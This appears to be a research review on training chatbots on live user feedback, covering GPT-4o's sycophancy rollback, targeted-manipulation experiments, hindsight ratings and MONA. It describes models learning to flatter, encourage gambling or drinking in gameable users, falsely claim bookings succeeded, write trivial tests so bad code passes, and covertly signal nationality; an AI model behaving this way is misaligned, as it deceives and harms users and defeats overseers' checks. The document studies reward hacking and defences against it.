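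OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal the new reward had trained the model to earn. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

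By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to blocking releases over such problems even when A/B test results look good.

### Whether people reward agreement

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users sometimes reward undeserved agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this at Meta on three public datasets in which people chose between answers. A language model graded how strongly each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved validation. Each margin below is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less validating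 one.

| | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Users of an open website | Crowdworkers acting as users | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +8.6% | +10.6% | +1.5% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4% | +3.4% | −2.3% |
| Low-stakes claims | +7.8% | +12.5% | +1.0% |
| High-stakes claims | +16.3% | +2.9% | +1.8% |

The overall preference for validation is weak, and much of it is for claims that deserve agreement. But the preference is much stronger for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers in their own conversations. These voters are more like users who tap a thumbs-up than paid annotators are. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the difference may not come from who was judging.

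Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested personalisation. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The profiles were synthetic, but the result makes OpenAI's suspicion about memory more plausible.

### Learning whom to manipulate

A profile can also help a model learn which users will reward bad advice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated users in four environments:

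| Environment | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a problem such as gambling or drinking | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking assistance | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A user is considering something harmful for the first time | To leave out the risks |
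| Political questions | A user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The environments contained about 128,000 opening situations. In each round, the model held 160 conversations per environment, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The program treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. It updated the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had safety training and behaved well in almost every environment, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

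In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy-talk users give sensible feedback. Only a minority, whom they call gameable, gave high ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

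The gradient shows why a small minority can be enough. If a share $q$ of users is gameable, then

$$\nabla_\theta J = q\,\nabla_\theta J_{\text{gameable}} + (1-q)\,\nabla_\theta J_{\text{others}}.$$

If the model can distinguish gameable users from other users, it can learn a different reply for each group. A small $q$ slows learning about gameable users but doesn't change which reply gets more reward from them. If the model can't distinguish the groups, it has to learn one reply for both. In that case, if encouragement raises the reward from a gameable user as much as it lowers the reward from anyone else, it increases average reward only when more than half of users are gameable.

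KTO's selection rule may also have amplified the influence of the minority of gameable users. If 2% of users are gameable, a sample of 160 conversations contains about three of them. If all three give top ratings, they supply three of the ten positive examples.

The user descriptions made gameable users easy to recognise, because they implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But the model also learned to use an arbitrary clue, and harmful behaviour emerged even faster when half of users were gameable and differed from the rest only in preferring red to blue. When the opening situations were identical, the model could distinguish the two groups only during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

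Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks didn't detect the problem. After training with 2% gameable users, the model scored no differently from the original model on them. This makes sense, because the benchmarks didn't contain the profiles that triggered the behaviour.

### What simulated users leave out

Williams and colleagues set out to show that targeted manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. Their simulation can't show how many real people would reward encouragement to gamble or steal, and they acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails.

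Simulated feedback is also far more plentiful than real feedback. An eighth of the simulated conversations produced a training label, whereas only one in a thousand of Meta's messages gets a heart. If gameable users account for 2% of messages and react at that rate, a company receives one reaction from them per 50,000 messages. This would slow learning, though 100 million messages would still contain 2,000 such reactions. Real users can also grow suspicious over several weeks, complain in public or leave.

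In the best later test, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) again used simulated users. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in modified versions of three of these environments. Half the users were gameable, so the experiment didn't retest the 2% result. Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy talk (rank correlation with size −0.84) but more in action advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72). Further experiments traced this difference to features such as whether the prompt gives the model the role of therapist and how openly it signals that a user is gameable. Most safety benchmarks failed to predict which models would become harmful, although a sycophancy benchmark did predict this for action advice.

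Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO instead of KTO. They argue that GRPO offers some protection because it can reinforce only behaviour the model already produces fairly often. But each run generated only about 3,000 replies. A harmful reply with a probability of 0.1% would appear about three times in a run, and thousands of times in a few million live conversations. The protection may therefore be weaker when a company trains on that many conversations.

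### How this differs from search

Training on live users differs from searching over candidate answers in several ways, but some of these differences come from training itself. Training against a frozen reward model, which the company doesn't update during the run, falls between the two.

| | Search with a fixed scorer | Training on a frozen reward model | Training on live users |
|---|---|---|---|
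| Scorer reacts to the policy | No | No | Yes |
| Policy shapes its next training data | No training takes place | Yes, the answers but not the scoring rule | Yes, both answers and reactions |
| An average can hide harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Errors persist in the weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who can notice | Developers with a better measure of quality | Developers with a better measure of quality | Developers, and users who can see the fault |

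A user's rating of a letter depends on what the assistant has led her to believe, while a fixed scorer always gives the same letter the same score. If the assistant drafts a letter for a tenant and assures her that she will certainly recover her deposit, she may rate the letter highly even if it is weak, because she expects it to work. The assistant can't change how a frozen reward model scores during training, but if that model was trained on ratings from users persuaded this way, it will score the same assurances highly.

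The policy also influences which users remain to give feedback. Suppose half of users like flattery and half dislike it, and each month 5% of those who like it and 20% of those who dislike it leave. After six months, 74% of the remaining users like flattery. The feedback looks better even though nobody has changed their mind. Users can also influence the model on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary accounts can spread false information to all users. Freezing the reward model stops both effects during a run, but they return when the company retrains the reward model on new logs.

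Averages can hide harm under all three methods. If a new version makes 2% of users 10 percentage points less likely to stay and everyone else 0.5 points more likely, average retention rises by 0.29 points. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a recommender test at Pinterest, where overall results on the home feed improved but retention and engagement declined among less active users. A search can also harm a minority if its scorer reads user profiles, but the policy limits how often. If the policy encourages a gambler in one reply out of 10,000, a best-of-16 search does so at most 0.16% of the time, whereas training can make that reply the usual one.

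When a company uses search, scoring several candidate replies and sending the best one, scoring errors affect only that request unless the company also trains on the chosen replies. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) make a rare comparison of search and training on the same reward. They work mainly at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. Their scorer predicts what real users will do next, such as agree, complain or return, and combines 26 of these predictions into one number. When the scorer chose between two candidates per turn in simulated conversations, predicted retention rose by 1.0 percentage point. With 64 candidates, the gain was 3.7 points and still increasing.

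Training on the same score with GRPO lengthened the chatbot's average message from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. Users agreed less, reported fewer insights and disengaged more, although the reward was meant to encourage the opposite. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a reward can be safe for selecting answers but unsafe for training. The scorer was frozen, so these failures didn't depend on users reacting to the policy. One method that used the scorer's choices as training data also failed, producing a model that repeated a filler word yet still had high predicted retention.

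Developers can check a search by comparing its top-scoring results with a better measure of quality, when they have one, but users often can't see what is wrong. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked with a sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and only seven could describe a relevant difference. Warning people may not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a perfectly rational user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. This user quickly detects extreme sycophancy, but milder forms can still lead the user to false beliefs.

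### Whether real users make hacks harder to sustain

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users who are trying to get work done will object. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. But a reward that captured exactly what users want could not be hacked, so this argument assumes the problem is already solved.

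The useful part of the argument concerns what users find out before they react. Suppose an appealing but flawed answer earns approval with probability $a$ if the user misses the flaw and $b$ if she discovers it. An honest answer earns approval with probability $h$, and users discover the flaw before reacting with probability $d$. Training favours the flawed answer when

$$(1-d)\,a + d\,b > h, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d < \frac{a-h}{a-b}.$$

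Suppose code that looks finished but crashes earns approval $a = 0.9$ from programmers who miss the crash and $b = 0.1$ from those who notice it, while an honest answer earns $h = 0.7$. Training favours the honest answer once more than a quarter of programmers notice the crash before giving feedback. Flattery is different because many people enjoy it even when they recognise it. If $b = 0.8$ and $h$ is still $0.7$, the flattering answer earns more approval than the honest one even if every user notices the flattery.

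Cursor's argument therefore holds when users see the result quickly and dislike it. It fails when the fault stays hidden, as with a subtle bug or a false claim that a flight is booked, or when users like the fault. It can also hold on average but fail for a minority of users, because a model that recognises users with a low $d$ can treat them differently.

The GPT-4o case contradicts the argument at the stage where Cursor needs it most. Users in the A/B test approved of the flawed model, which gave OpenAI a reason to release it. After the full release, user feedback helped to expose the problem within two days. Many users can expose a hack sooner than a benchmark would, but this protects them only if the company is willing to act despite favourable metrics. Similarly, Cursor discovered through monitoring, not the reward, that Composer was falling back on clarifying questions.

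### Small weights, filters and constraints

The simplest remedy is to give user reactions a small weight. Suppose a hack gains $g$ on the user reward and loses $c$ on the others. With a weight of $w$ on user reactions, training favours the hack when

$$w\,g > c.$$

A small weight $w$ helps only if another reward penalises the hack. If none does, the penalty $c$ is zero and any positive weight favours the hack. Han and colleagues reduced the "bye" hack by lowering the weight on hearts, but they consider complete prevention an open problem. The GPT-4o update raises another difficulty, because a safe weight can become unsafe when another change weakens the primary reward.

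After version 12 failed, Nie and colleagues used predicted user reactions only to help rank candidate replies for imitation, which limits how fast a hack can spread. If each new version imitates the best of four candidates, a given reply can become at most four times as likely with each version. Over eight versions the limit is $4^8$, about 65,000 times, so repeated filtering can still change a model a lot. They don't report how much the restriction alone helped.

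Williams and colleagues tried a different filter, using GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but in booking assistance the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage users from booking, a subtler form of deception that still earned good ratings. Using the rejected replies as negative examples brought no clear improvement. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations but improved the model's benchmark scores, which could make a harmful model look safe.

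A company could also set minimum standards instead of adding weighted rewards together. It would maximise the user reward $u$ while keeping each other measure $q_j$, such as honesty, above a floor $c_j$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[u] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[q_j] \ge c_j .$$

A training program can enforce this minimum by raising the weight on $q_j$ whenever its average drops below the floor. If a new reward starts to outweigh honesty, the weight on honesty rises, whereas a fixed weighted sum would let honesty fall. But the average can stay above the floor even when a few users are harmed. If honesty drops by one point for 2% of users, the average falls by only 0.02. A floor for each answer would prevent this, if the company can measure honesty in a single answer.

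Zhu and colleagues say their combination of 26 signals works like a constraint, although it is a fixed weighted sum. Rewarding user agreement alone achieved about 95% of the combination's gain in predicted retention, but users then wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. Of the options they tested, only the full combination increased appreciation and positive feelings without significantly changing distress or negative feelings. In a live A/B test, a model trained on preferences derived from the combination improved long-term retention. The study, which a company ran on its own product, supports balancing many signals more than it supports constraints. A proper test of constraints would compare a floor with a weighted sum on the same live feedback.

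### Ratings after the consequences are known

A user who learns how the advice turned out can rate it more accurately, which raises $d$ in the inequality for flawed answers. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated outcomes for this. An evaluator reads the conversation, sees what would probably happen after the user acts on it, and then rates the assistant.

The argument for hindsight ratings depends on who predicts the outcome. When a user rates a conversation immediately, she predicts the outcome from beliefs the assistant has just influenced, so the assistant can raise its reward by making her too optimistic. With hindsight, a separate model supplies the outcome without reading the conversation. Its predictions may be wrong, but the assistant can't make them more favorable by misleading the user.

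In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers who couldn't see all the details of three products. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature got −1. Otherwise, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable one cost $400 gave 0.8. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed utility below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution.

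Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, half of whom used each version.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings hardly distinguished the two models, so an A/B test based on them would have missed the difference. But the participants were choosing imaginary products to meet requirements the researchers had given them, and the answers were written in advance. The outcome was also easy to simulate, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. It is much harder to simulate how a landlord will respond to a letter, or how a year of flattery affects someone's judgement.

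The method also has little effect on faults that people like. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, hindsight training reduced the score only from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 0.700. A company could avoid simulation by asking the tenant for a rating after her landlord replies, but then feedback would arrive later and less often.

### Why better credit assignment can help a hack

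Some hacks take more than one message. Suppose the assistant first tells the tenant, falsely, that people in her position almost never recover a deposit. An ordinary letter later seems impressive by comparison, and her chance of giving a thumbs-up rises from 20% to 30%. The false message therefore receives a credit of +0.10, the same as the clarifying question in the earlier example.

Credit assignment measures how much a message changed the reward, regardless of whether the message helped or misled the user. A method accurate enough to reward the helpful question will therefore also reward the false warning. Training only the last message rewards neither message, and a very noisy method also fails to pick them out. If the true success rates are 20% and 30%, a company needs only about 150 conversations with each opening for the difference to reach two standard errors. Better critics, longer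 horizons and more precise credit make both useful and harmful plans easier to learn.

Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. Training was unstable at that length, and they suspect their method was too weak to learn longer strategies. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long-horizon training improve.

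Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove this incentive. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward $r^I$ and an overseer's judgement $r^A$ of how useful it will be later:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_\pi \big(r^I(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big).$$

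The overseer judges the false warning when the assistant writes it, before anyone knows whether the conversation will earn a thumbs-up. An overseer who sees no value in discouraging the tenant gives the warning a low score, even without recognising the whole scheme, and a later thumbs-up can't change that score.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests so that bad code would pass. In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality and then made a decision from the summary. Nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and the ordinarily trained model learned to hint at it through the tone of the summary. MONA prevented both hacks with the same rewards by not passing credit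 from the second step back to the first. The third setting was a simple grid world where an agent could block a camera and collect its reward twice. This hack became more likely as the training horizon grew.

MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on what happens afterwards. When Farquhar and colleagues judged each loan summary by the decision a frozen model made from it, the model writing the summaries learned to influence that decision, and nationality affected the outcome again. They therefore criticise hindsight feedback such as that of Liang and colleagues. Hindsight feedback can expose a single false claim about a television, but it again rewards early steps for their consequences, including those a model achieves by manipulation. They prefer to combine foresight with other methods for catching bad individual answers. MONA can't prevent those, so a flattering reply that earns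 immediate approval is rewarded as much as before.

A model trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo could safely learn from the results of its games because Go has an exact rule for winning. User approval is much less reliable, but Farquhar and colleagues still don't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can usually detect and correct today's hacks and the method may reduce performance.

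A chat assistant trained with MONA would lose some of the information in delayed feedback. If an odd-looking early question led to better letters, MONA couldn't use the later thumbs-ups to reinforce it. The question would earn credit only if the overseer could see its value when the assistant asked it.
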